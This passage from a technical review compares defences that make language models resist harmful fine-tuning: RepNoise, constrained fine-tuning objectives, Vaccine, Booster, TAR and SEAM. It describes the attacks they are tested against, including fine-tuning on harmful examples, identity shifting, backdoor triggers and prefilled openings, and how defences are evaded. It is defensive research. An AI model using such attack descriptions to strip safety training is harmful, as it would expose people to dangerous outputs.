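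Harmless fine-tuning before an attack weakened the defence in some cases. After training on each of the five tasks, the researchers attacked with 1,000 harmful examples at the lowest learning rate. The defended model scored 0.27 after training on a collection of news texts and 0.08 or less after the other four tasks. The undefended model scored 0.55 to 0.75.

RepNoise was less effective against two of the 2023 attacks by Qi, Zeng and colleagues. On a 1-to-5 harmfulness scale scored by GPT-4, identity shifting raised the undefended model's score from 1.02 to 4.2 and the defended model's from 1.03 to 3.4. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the undefended model's score from 1.02 to 1.68 and the defended model's from 1.16 to 2.13. Rosati and colleagues conclude that RepNoise defends against both attacks, but it only reduced the damage from identity shifting, and the defended model ended up more harmful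 than the undefended one after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

### Sensitivity to the settings

The method works only within a narrow range of settings. The table shows how a single change to the defence affects the score after the strongest attack in the main experiment. Without a defence, the score was 0.73.

| Defence | Score after attack |
|---|---|
| Published settings, 10,000 pairs | 0.12 |
| 2,500 pairs | 0.68 |
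| 1,000 pairs | 0.73 |
| Defence learning rate doubled | 0.74 |
| Two passes through the defence data | 0.78 |
| β ten times higher | 0.38 |
| β ten times lower | 0.75 |
| Noise term removed | 0.71 |
| Ascent term removed | 0.74 |
| Question not masked | 0.74 |
| Ascent at the output only | 0.65 |

Every component was necessary against this attack, but their contributions differed against weaker ones. Without the noise term, the model scored 0.08 with 1,000 examples at the lowest learning rate and 0.32 at the highest. The version with stability and ascent only at the output scored 0.26 and 0.77 respectively. Applying ascent at every layer therefore seems to account for much of the gain against small attacks, while the noise term seems to matter more as the attack grows. The noise term without ascent was worse than no defence, scoring 0.77 in the weakest attack.

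The paper's formula applies β to the ascent term, as above, but its step-by-step algorithm applies it to the noise term. The published settings are α = 1 and β = 0.001, so one of these two terms had a thousandth of the other's weight, but it is unclear which.

The defence's success also depends on the random seed, which determines things like the order of the training data. Under the strongest attack, the defence held with the standard seed of 42 but failed with seeds 7 and 17, with scores of 0.75 and 0.77. (The score for seed 17 comes from the paper's table, but the text describes that seed as a success.) Rosati and colleagues did not choose seed 42 for its results, but they seem to have used it while searching through up to 630 combinations of settings, and the search results they report come from the same strong attack. Some of the success in the main table may therefore be a product of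 the search. They acknowledge the sensitivity to the seed as a limitation and gave it as their reason for not reporting averages over seeds. According to Zloczower and colleagues, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) overturned some of the original conclusions by changing the seed and other conditions of the attack.

### Depth across the network's layers

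Rosati and colleagues attribute RepNoise's success to its depth, meaning how many of the network's layers it changes. They compared the parameters of each layer in defended and undefended models. The version with only stability and ascent at the output changed mostly the last layers, while RepNoise changed all layers more evenly.

To test whether this mattered, they froze some of Llama's 32 layers during RepNoise training and then attacked the model.

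| Layers frozen during the defence | 3 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| No defence | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The defence needed changes to the early layers but not to the late ones. Li and colleagues conclude in their survey that the removal of harmful information must begin in the lower layers. That is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't rule out poor tuning as the explanation. The researchers chose the settings for training all the layers at once, and much smaller changes than freezing a third of the network were enough to make the defence fail. One result also looks like noise, because freezing the last layer alone ruined the defence against 10,000 examples, while freezing layers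 20 to 31, which should include the last one, did not.

Rosati and colleagues did, however, vary the depth of their defence and run the attack each time. This is a strength over the evidence for token depth, for which Qi and colleagues fine-tuned only one deepened model on harmful data.

The result concerns depth in layers and gives little evidence about token depth, since RepNoise does not train the model to return to a refusal. It does overlap with recovery training in that it raises the loss on every token of a harmful answer, including the late ones, and its benefit could come partly from that. Testing the defended model with prefilled harmful openings would show whether it had also gained token depth, but the paper's tests of inference-time attacks do not include prefilling.

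### Whether the information was removed or hidden

The most direct evidence for removal comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a layer's activations whether a text is harmful. Rosati and colleagues trained probes on 15,000 questions and answers from BeaverTails, half of them unsafe. The probes were significantly less accurate on a RepNoise model than on the original, and a harmful attack did not restore their accuracy.

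That model was an earlier version with β set to 4, which scored 0.65 after the strongest attack and so offered little resistance. On the published version, which resisted well, average probe accuracy was only 0.003 lower than on the original model, which could be due to chance. The version that lost more of this information therefore resisted less. A probe also measures only whether the activations distinguish harmful text from harmless text, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the model knows how to carry out a harmful request.

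Two other measurements are weaker evidence of removal. RepNoise lowered the probability of harmful text fairly evenly across the layers, but its ascent term trains directly for that. In a two-dimensional projection of the last layer's activations, harmful texts were less spread out than in the original model, but two dimensions capture only a small part of what the activations contain.

Another result suggests that missing information cannot fully explain RepNoise's resistance. As a control, the researchers trained a copy of Llama that started with random parameters, and so had no information about harm or anything else. After 10,000 harmful examples it scored 0.82 to 0.86, because it had learned to imitate the attack data. The RepNoise model scored 0.12 or 0.13 on the same data. If resistance came only from the absence of harmful information, the random model should have resisted at least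 as well. Something in the defended parameters must make harmful text harder to learn, or keep the refusals in place. In their 2026 work on convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues treat such defences as ways to slow an attacker's training, which fits this result better than removal does.

The control also shows that the harmfulness classifier can give a high score to a model that merely imitates harmful answers. A successful attack on RepNoise therefore doesn't prove that the model kept its old knowledge.

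RepNoise also gave much less protection to a model without safety training. It reduced the harmfulness score of the Llama-2-7B base model from 0.58 to 0.08, but fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples at the lowest learning rate raised the score to 0.63, compared with 0.71 without the defence. Most of a model's knowledge of harmful subjects comes from pretraining, so a method that erased this knowledge should have protected the base model too. This suggests that RepNoise mostly strengthens existing refusals.

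A test of factual knowledge avoids the problem of imitation. Before the 2026 retraining on hazardous biology, the RepNoise model answered 32.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. During retraining, its score recovered to over 60% within about 40 steps at all but the lowest learning rate, which suggests that RepNoise had hidden much of the knowledge without removing it.

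## Experiments that constrain the first tokens during a customer's fine-tuning

RepNoise tries to remove harmful knowledge before fine-tuning. A provider of hosted fine-tuning can instead limit how much a customer's data change the model. Qi and colleagues designed such a limit after finding that harmful fine-tuning changes a model's predictions most at the first few tokens of an answer. A training objective that keeps those predictions near their original values should preserve refusals while the rest of the answer adapts to the customer's task. The experiment also tests the idea that alignment is shallow, because protecting those tokens would achieve little if most of the damage happened elsewhere.

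### The token-wise constrained objective

The provider keeps a frozen copy of the safety-trained model and trains a second copy on the customer's examples. In place of the ordinary loss, training minimises

loss = − Σₜ (2/βₜ) × log σ( βₜ × log [ P_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / P_aligned(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ] )

averaged over the customer's examples. Here x is a request in the customer's data and yₜ is the token at position t of its target answer. P_θ is the probability from the model in training, whose parameters are θ, and P_aligned is the probability from the frozen copy. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The provider chooses a positive number βₜ for each position, and a larger βₜ means a tighter constraint.

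The gradient makes the effect easier to see. Let Δₜ be the aligned model's log-probability of the token minus the fine-tuned model's:

Δₜ = log P_aligned(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log P_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The loss at one position is then (2/βₜ) × log(1 + e^(βₜΔₜ)). The derivative of log(1 + eᶻ) is σ(z), so the chain rule gives

gradient = (2/βₜ) × σ(βₜΔₜ) × βₜ × ∇Δₜ = 2σ(βₜΔₜ) × [ −∇ log P_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

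The part in square brackets is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient. The constraint multiplies it by a weight, 2σ(βₜΔₜ), that depends on how far training has changed that token's probability. At the start the two models are identical, so Δₜ is 0 and the weight is 1. As training makes the token more likely, Δₜ becomes negative and the weight shrinks.

| Rise in log-probability | Probability multiplied by | Weight at β = 2 | Weight at β = 0.5 | Weight at β = 0.1 |
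|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.036 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.00009 | 0.15 | 0.76 |

Once fine-tuning has raised a token's log-probability by 5, learning has practically stopped at a position with β = 2 but continues at three quarters of its normal strength at one with β = 0.1. The constraint hardly affects tokens that the aligned model already considered likely, since a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise by only about 0.1 in log-probability. If fine-tuning makes a token less likely than it was in the aligned model, the weight on its gradient rises towards 2, which pushes its probability back up.

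Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth and 0.1 for all later ones. They show that the objective becomes ordinary fine-tuning as β approaches 0. When β is very large, the loss approaches 2 × max(Δₜ, 0), which does not reward making a token more likely than it was before fine-tuning.

They prove that this limiting loss reaches its minimum only when the two models agree exactly, provided that every possible token can follow every context in the data. Real datasets usually contain only one continuation for each context. With such data, the objective limits how much more likely the customer's own answers can become, but it has no term covering harmful requests missing from the data. Experiments are needed to test whether the model still refuses those requests.

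### Results on Llama-2 and Gemma

The tests used Gemma and the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, with the same three attacks and three harmless tasks as the later fine-tuning of the deepened model. Each rate is an average over three runs. Before fine-tuning, no rate was above 1.8%.

| Attack success rate after training on | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
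|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Maths problems | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, the constrained Gemma was about as safe as before. No attack raised the rate of harmful answers above 10.9% for either constrained model, whereas the deepened Llama still gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests after each of these attacks.

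The scores for usefulness measure overlap with a reference answer for the first two tasks and the share of correct answers for maths.

| Usefulness | Llama-2, before | Ordinary | Constrained | Gemma, before | Ordinary | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation summaries | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 | 36.0 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| Database queries | 14.9 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 88.0 | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| Maths problems | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 | 28.5 | 63.3 | 63.6 |

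The only clear cost is in maths on Llama, where the constrained model made about three quarters of the gain that ordinary fine-tuning produced.

These success rates may not reflect some drift in the models, because the sampling method in these tests never produces a compliant opening as long as the probability of a refusal opening stays above 0.6. A customer who can change the sampling settings might get one.

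### Which parts of the method do the work

Qi and colleagues repeated the Llama experiments with the same β for every token to check that the stronger constraint on the opening matters. The first three rows give attack success rates, and the other rows give usefulness.

| Training data | Stronger on first five tokens | β = 0.1 throughout | β = 0.5 throughout | β = 2 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
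| 100 harmful examples | 4.6% | 86.2% | 7.2% | 0.5% |
| Identity shifting | 8.1% | 41.6% | 17.1% | 3.4% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 10.9% | 74.4% | 24.3% | 1.4% |
| Conversation summaries | 50.1 | 51.7 | 49.8 | 42.5 |
| Database queries | 98.5 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 92.6 |
| Maths problems | 37.4 | 39.4 | 34.8 | 2.1 |

The first two columns of results differ only in how tightly the fine-tuning objective constrains the first five tokens. The tighter constraint reduced the attack success rate on harmful examples from 86.2% to 4.6%. This is the most direct evidence that harmful fine-tuning, at least in this form, works by changing the opening of the answer, whereas the gradient plots showed only that the opening changes most.

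The evidence for constraining the opening more tightly is weaker when the comparison is with β = 0.5 throughout. That version also stopped most of the harm from the harmful examples and scored almost as well on two of the three tasks. Concentrating the constraint on the opening helped more against the other two attacks. With β = 2 throughout, the model was safest but solved only 2.1% of the maths problems, down from 25.5% before fine-tuning, so the tight constraint did more than prevent learning. The paper does not explain this drop.

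The other ablation tests the learning-rate warm-up. The constraint needs the warm-up because the weight is 1 at the start, so without it the first updates would be as large as in the ordinary fine-tuning that undid Llama's safety in six updates. The table shows attack success rates for the warm-up alone, the constraint alone and both together.

| Training data | Warm-up alone | Constraint alone | Both |
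|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Identity shifting | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Conversation summaries | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Maths problems | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

When the fine-tuning data contains harmful examples, the constraint prevents most of the loss of safety, and the warm-up prevents most of what remains. Against identity shifting, neither is enough alone. On harmless data, the warm-up alone is nearly as good as the combination, and on conversation summaries the constraint alone did not help. The main results compare ordinary fine-tuning without a warm-up to constrained fine-tuning with one, so they overstate what the constraint adds for honest customers.

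Applying the full method to the deepened Llama gave mixed results. The attack success rate was higher than for the original model after the harmful examples (5.2% vs. 4.6%) and the backdoor (12.7% vs. 10.9%). It was lower after identity shifting (3.0% vs. 8.1%) and on the three harmless tasks, where it was at most 1.2%. Deepening helped considerably when Qi and colleagues left out the warm-up, reducing the rate from 29.1% to 9.4% after the harmful examples and from 69.6% to 28.8% after identity shifting. The deepened model may lose less safety in those first, nearly unconstrained updates.

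### Later tokens can still change

After the fifth token, the customer's data train the model almost as strongly as in ordinary fine-tuning. Harmful data can still teach the model to write harmful text later in an answer, but the protected opening stops it from reaching that point. The fine-tuning tests do not show how the constrained models would respond to a prefilled harmful opening, so a provider that uses this objective would be wise not to offer prefilling on the resulting models.

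Qi and colleagues say in the conference version that their defence may be imperfect and may face adaptive attacks. Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *No, of Course I Can!* that fine-tuning can evade protection of the first tokens by changing later parts of the answer. The low rates above are therefore for attacks that were not designed to evade the defence.

### Constraining by content instead of position

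Later methods choose which tokens to protect by their content. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) finds that when a KL penalty on the whole answer is too weak, the model loses confidence in the tokens that matter for refusing, which the paper calls safety tokens. Its method applies a stronger penalty to those tokens and lets the customer's task mainly shape the others.

Goel and colleagues vary the constraint between training examples. They released their method, adaptive regularisation, in February 2026. It combines the ordinary loss with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model:

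loss = (1 − w) × ordinary loss + w × KL penalty, where w = 0.1 + 0.8 × s

The number s is an estimate of how risky the current batch of examples is, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. The penalty has one ninth the weight of the ordinary loss at s = 0 and nine times its weight at s = 1. It applies at every position of the answer, not only at the opening tokens.

The estimate comes from either a linear classifier for harmful requests or a separate language model. The classifier is applied to the original model's activations, and the researchers trained it on examples from PROBE-Bench, their collection of 11,332 safe and harmful samples. The language model, gpt-oss-20b, rates answers from 1 to 5, and the rating is rescaled to s = (rating − 1) / 4. The two sources gave nearly the same protection, with attack success rates within about 0.3 points of each other on all five models tested.

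The main attack was the fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples that had raised the attack success rate to at least 96% on all five undefended models. The table compares adaptive regularisation with the older token-wise constraint of Qi and colleagues, which Goel and colleagues ran as a baseline on newer models.

| Model | Harmful examples, token-wise | Adaptive | Identity shifting, token-wise | Adaptive | Backdoor, token-wise | Adaptive |
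|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 5.3% | 1.7% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 9.3% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3% | 3.7% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 21.0% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.7% | 6.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 42.3% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.7% | 5.7% | 20.2% | 16.0% | 46.0% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.0% | 9.1% | 16.5% | 15.8% | 44.3% | 18.0% |

The token-wise constraint again stopped most of the harm from openly harmful examples, but it was much weaker against the backdoor than in the original experiments. Adaptive regularisation has a clear advantage against the backdoor. Two other defences that a provider can apply did far worse against the harmful examples. Lisa, which alternates between safety data and the customer's data, left rates of 63% to 69%. Antidote, which after fine-tuning deletes parameters linked to harmful behaviour, left rates of 59% to 64%.

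The harmful examples and the test requests both came from HEx-PHI, so the penalty acted on the kind of request used in the test, and probably on many of the same requests. Scores on four other benchmarks partly address this concern. On HarmBench, the average share of harmful answers was 0.095 with adaptive regularisation, 0.109 with the token-wise constraint and 0.853 with neither. The protection evidently extends to other requests, but most of the difference between the two methods on HEx-PHI disappears.

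Adaptive regularisation is weakest against identity shifting, which trains the model to be obedient. The training examples need not contain an openly harmful request, so a risk estimate may miss them. On the two Qwen models, adaptive regularisation left rates of about 16%, compared with only 21% to 23% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The penalty also preserves faults in the original model. In the backdoor test, before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B answered 17.0% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning, which included refusals to such requests, lowered this to 3.3%, but adaptive regularisation lowered it only to 12.3%.

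When harmful examples made up 1% to 9% of an otherwise harmless instruction dataset, ordinary fine-tuning gave attack success rates of 63% to 95%, while adaptive regularisation kept them between 1% and 9%. Adaptive regularisation slightly reduced the win rate on ordinary instructions, which averaged about 0.69 over all models and mixtures, compared with 0.71 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.68 for the token-wise constraint. The paper's statement that adaptive regularisation slightly improves performance at higher shares of harmful data does not match its table.

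The maths results are less reassuring. After training on harmless maths problems with the defence, Phi-3.5-mini answered 19.0% of harmful requests, up from about 1% beforehand. Training without the defence also made four of the five models worse at maths. Accuracy on this task is therefore a poor measure of whether a defence lets a model learn, because a defence that blocks learning would also prevent the decline.

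It is also unclear how much the adaptation itself contributes. In a separate test with fixed weights of 0.1 for the ordinary loss and 0.9 for the penalty, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on harmful examples was 9.3% on Qwen2.5-3B and 6.7% on Llama-3.2-3B, almost the same as with adaptation. This is expected, because s stays near 1 on purely harmful data and the adaptive weights hardly vary. Adaptation should help on harmless and mixed data, where a fixed heavy penalty would hold back learning, but the mixed-data comparison does not include such a penalty. Goel and colleagues prove that an adaptive weight does at least as well as any fixed one, assuming that the true risk of each example and the best weight for it are known.

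### The provider has to run the training

All these methods change the fine-tuning procedure and not the published weights, so they don't protect open-weight models, however well they perform in hosted fine-tuning. A developer who publishes weights has to rely on defences applied before release, including regularisers added to the safety training.

A provider hosting fine-tuning also has to control more than the loss. The warm-up results show that the learning-rate schedule matters, and in a test by Goel and colleagues on Qwen2.5-3B, the token-wise constraint lost much of its effect at higher learning rates, while adaptive regularisation did not. The frozen reference must remain the original safety-trained model if a customer starts a second run. If the result of the first run became the reference, every Δₜ would return to 0 and every weight to 1, and the protected tokens could move further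 with each run. The provider must also not release the fine-tuned weights to the customer, because it could not control any further training on them.

Keeping the reference model loaded doubles peak memory but adds almost no training time, according to Goel and colleagues. Storing the reference model's predictions in advance cuts the extra memory to between 5% and 25%, but requires a large cache, which they estimate at about 74 GB for 300 long examples. This option therefore suits small datasets better than the tens of thousands of examples that some customers upload.

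## Safety training that anticipates later fine-tuning

Defences built in before release usually add a regulariser to safety training. These regularisers aim to make alignment harder for later fine-tuning to undo, whichever tokens the alignment depends on, whereas recovery training aims to spread refusals over more tokens.

### Anchoring and self-destruction

Zloczower and colleagues compared fifteen defences and sorted them by whether they try to stop the attacked model from becoming harmful or from staying capable. Twelve use anchoring, which keeps the model's average loss on harmful answers high while the attacker trains to lower it. The other three use self-destruction, which lets that loss fall but makes the loss on ordinary tasks rise with it, so the attacker ends up with a model that complies with harmful requests but is of little use.

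They also identified four loss templates for representing the future attack in a training objective. All four start from an ordinary alignment loss, L_align(θ) = L_s(θ) + L_c(θ), where θ is the model's parameters, L_s is the loss on refusals of harmful requests and L_c is the loss on ordinary tasks. L_h is the harmful loss, and α, β and λ are weights chosen by the developer.

| Template | Training objective | Plain reading |
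|---|---|---|
| Stability under small perturbations | max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ), plus λ × L_c(θ) | Keep the model aligned under the worst change from a limited set Δ |
| Removal of harmful information | L_align(θ) − β × L_h(θ) + α × R_purge(θ) | Make harmful answers unlikely and strip useful structure from the activations behind them |
| Look-ahead | L_align(θ) + λ × R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ) | Simulate an attack and penalise what the model has become after it |
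| Trained link | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ) | Make learning harmful answers damage ordinary ability |

RepNoise is the main example of the removal template. The templates are not sharply separated. For example, the paper's table lists AntiDote, which trains a model against generated adversarial add-ons, under small perturbations, while the text puts it under look-ahead.

### Small perturbations: Vaccine

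Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on ordinary data mixed with harmful examples, and compared its activations on the original refusal data before and after fine-tuning. The more harmful examples the mixture contained, the further the activations moved and the higher the loss on the refusals rose. They call this movement harmful embedding drift and conjecture that it breaks the alignment. The drift may equally be a by-product of the broken alignment, since any training that removes refusals has to change the activations that produce them.

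Their remedy is to train the refusals while artificially shifting the activations:

min over w, max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of the loss on refusals when each layer l outputs eₗ + εₗ

Here w is the weights, eₗ is the normal output of layer l, and ρ limits the total size of the shift across all layers. Each training update takes two passes through the model.

1. The inner step finds the most damaging shift. It computes the gradient of the refusal loss with respect to every layer's output and sets εₗ = ρ × ∇ₗ / ‖∇‖, where ∇ₗ is the gradient at layer l and ‖∇‖ is the size of all the layers' gradients together. If a model had two layers with gradients of size 3 and 4, then ‖∇‖ would be 5, and with ρ = 2 the shifts would have sizes 1.2 and 1.6.
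2. The outer step runs the same refusals with the shifts in place and updates the weights to lower the resulting loss.

The test imitated a hosted service. The customer's dataset had 1,000 examples, mostly film reviews to classify as positive or negative, with some harmful examples from BeaverTails. Fine-tuning ran for 20 epochs. The harmful score in the table is the percentage of 500 answers that a moderation model classified as unsafe.

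| Harmful share of customer data | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 34.2 | 65.6 | 81.0 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Ordinary safety training | 48.6 | 49.8 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 60.0 |
| Vaccine | 42.4 | 42.2 | 42.8 | 48.2 | 56.6 |

Vaccine's largest gain was 9.8 points, at 5% harmful data, and it shrank to 3.4 points at 20%. But Vaccine was already 6.2 points ahead when the customer's data contained nothing harmful, which means much of the gain came from something other than resistance to harmful data. The models were also unsafe by ordinary standards. The Vaccine model scored 43.8% before customer fine-tuning, so this is a poor test of how well the method protects a model that reliably refuses.

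The method reduced usefulness only slightly, with accuracy on the film reviews at most 1.8 points lower than after ordinary safety training. Each update took about twice as long, 0.73 seconds instead of 0.37. Larger shifts made the model safer but less accurate. When Huang and colleagues raised ρ from 2 to 10, the harmful score fell from 49.0% to 44.2% and accuracy fell from 93.6% to 89.0%.

Other methods vary what the developer perturbs. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) perturbs only some layers, because storing activations and gradients for all of them takes a lot of memory. VAA perturbs the weights instead of the activations. It uses a trial harmful fine-tuning to find which safety examples the model forgets, then gives those examples more influence in the real safety training. LoX takes the change that safety training made to the weights and extends it along its main directions, without further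 training.

### One simulated step: Booster

Vaccine's training uses no harmful answers. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, added them in order to simulate the attacker's next update. Their objective is

f(w) + λ × [ h(w) − h(w − α × ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖) ]

where f is the loss on refusals and h is the loss on harmful answers. The expression inside the second h gives the weights after one attack step of length α. The square bracket is therefore the amount by which that step would reduce the harmful loss. Over a short step the reduction is about α × ‖∇h(w)‖, so the regulariser in effect penalises the steepness of the harmful loss.

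Each update takes three passes, which compute the gradient on refusals, the gradient on harmful answers, and the harmful gradient again after the simulated step to w′. The weights move against ∇f(w) + λ × [∇h(w) − ∇h(w′)]. This formula leaves out how w′ depends on w, which avoids computing second derivatives. The omitted part is of order α², so the approximation is close when the simulated step is short.

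Deeper alignment raises the harmful loss from which an attacker starts, whereas Booster mainly slows the fall in that loss during fine-tuning. In the paper's measurements, the Booster model started with a lower harmful loss than the ordinary safety-trained model, but its loss fell more slowly. Comparing only the starting losses would have made Booster look like the weaker defence.

The default test again used 20 epochs of fine-tuning on 1,000 customer examples, 10% of them harmful. The harmful examples were different from those used to build the defence but came from the same source. Huang and colleagues also varied the size of the customer's dataset. The table gives harmful scores as percentages.

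| Customer examples, 10% harmful | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13.6 | 33.7 | 63.9 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| Vaccine | 4.5 | 28.3 | 53.6 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| Booster | 3.8 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 33.6 | 50.9 |

At the default size, Booster cut the harmful score by 25.4 points. The Booster model was as harmful with 2,000 examples as the ordinary model was with 1,000, and at 2,500 it was roughly as harmful as the ordinary model would be at about 1,300. In this setting, Booster about doubled the number of training examples the attack needed. Vaccine raised that number by perhaps 15% at the default size.

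The gain also held for Gemma-2-9B (64.3% to 11.2%) and for customers who trained on news classification (30.7% to 7.1%). It almost disappeared for customers who trained on general instructions, with the score falling only from 40.7% to 36.7%. The longer training in that run (700 examples for 100 epochs) may explain the difference, but the kind of data also changed.

Booster did not reduce accuracy on the film reviews. After harmless fine-tuning, the Booster model was even more accurate than the ordinary one, at 92.9% against 81.5%. Huang and colleagues suspect that ordinary safety training had overfitted, so that the model also refused harmless requests. Zloczower and colleagues write that every defence they surveyed includes a loss term for ordinary tasks, but the objectives of both Vaccine and Booster train only on refusals, so nothing in them directly discourages such overfitting. Safety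 training with Booster took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54 and used about 8.5 GB more memory. A provider does this training once, whereas constraints on fine-tuning add computation to every customer's run.

Poorly chosen settings can make the defence far worse than no defence. Making the simulated step five times longer raised the harmful score to 72.4%, and increasing λ from 5 to 100 raised it to 77.2%. Small differences in score are also unreliable, since what appears to be the same default configuration scored 8.3% in one of the paper's experiments and 4.0% in another.

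### Many simulated steps: TAR

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulate whole attacks. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), is meant for models with released weights, and they assume an attacker with a limited budget, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning. The developer first installs an ordinary safeguard and then strengthens it with nested training.

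1. In the inner loop, the software copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps with an attack drawn from a prepared set. It keeps the weights from several points along the way.
2. At each of these points, it measures how badly the safeguard has suffered, using what the paper calls a tamper-resistance loss.
3. In the outer step, it averages the gradients of that loss and applies them to the original model, together with a gradient that preserves ordinary ability. It treats the attack as a fixed displacement of the weights, so it never has to differentiate through the 64 steps.

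The choice of tamper-resistance loss mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the attacker's own loss, the model learned to make that loss very high during the first few attack steps, but the simulated attacker soon recovered. Maximising entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all possible next tokens, worked better. The attack then made no progress at any of the 64 steps. For refusals they used the DPO loss, with refusals as the preferred answers.

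Their main experiments used the WMDP benchmark, whose multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Guessing gives 25%. They trained the defence into Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 750 outer steps per subject, then ran 24 to 26 different attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The last two columns give accuracy before any attack on general-knowledge questions from other subjects.

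| Subject | WMDP, undefended | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attacks | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

The best of four rival methods ended with hazardous-knowledge scores of 61.3%, 44.3% and 41.3% after attacks, close to the undefended model. TAR's gain was therefore large, but it lowered general knowledge by an average of 10.6 points. Developers can give up some tamper resistance to keep more general knowledge. With a quarter of the weight on the tamper-resistance loss, the biology model scored 62.5% on general knowledge, but its hazardous-knowledge score after attacks rose to 39.9%.

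TAR's reputation as a strong defence comes mostly from the knowledge experiments. Its results for refusals, which are the ones relevant to harmful fine-tuning, are much weaker. After five attacks, the average success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% for the original Llama. (The 63.9% is from the paper's table; its text gives 61.7%.) TAR also lowered the model's score on a ten-point test of conversation from 8.1 to 6.3.

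When attacks on TAR models failed to recover the hazardous knowledge, they also left the models with low general accuracy. Tamirisa and colleagues accept this because they consider keeping the model useful to be the attacker's problem, but they warn that an honest user whose data included text from the restricted subject would also be left with a damaged model. TAR counts as anchoring in the taxonomy, but this side effect closely resembles self-destruction. Fine-tuning on unrelated material worked normally. Training the biology-defended model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its WMDP score only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

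Tamirisa and colleagues have since qualified their original claim about longer attacks. Because of a bug in a software library, their test attacks had used data in orders already seen during the defence's training. With the bug fixed, they confirmed an independent finding that resistance at 1,000 steps varies with the order of the data. At 500 steps, the defence still resisted nearly all their attacks.

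### Linking harmful learning to loss of ability

Look-ahead training can also make a model self-destruct under harmful fine-tuning. CTRAP simulates one harmful step, as Booster does, but then trains the resulting model to output a fixed error token on ordinary dialogue. If an attacker moves the weights in that direction, the model should stop working.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, build the link without simulating an attack. Their method, SEAM, works on the relationship between two gradients at the current weights. One, gₐ, is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, and the other, g_b, is the gradient of the loss on ordinary instructions. The regulariser is their cosine similarity, which falls to −1 when they point in opposite directions. An attacker's step of size η moves the weights by −η × gₐ, which changes the ordinary loss by about

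−η × ‖gₐ‖ × ‖g_b‖ × cos(gₐ, g_b)

If the cosine is negative, this change is positive, so every step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary tasks.

The full objective is L_ul + α × L_up + β × L_sd, where L_sd is the cosine. L_up trains refusals, and L_ul raises the harmful loss so that the attack needs more steps and does more damage. Minimising the cosine directly would require second derivatives, so Wang and colleagues estimate its gradient by recomputing gₐ and g_b after a tiny displacement of the weights and taking the differences. This step roughly tripled the training time.

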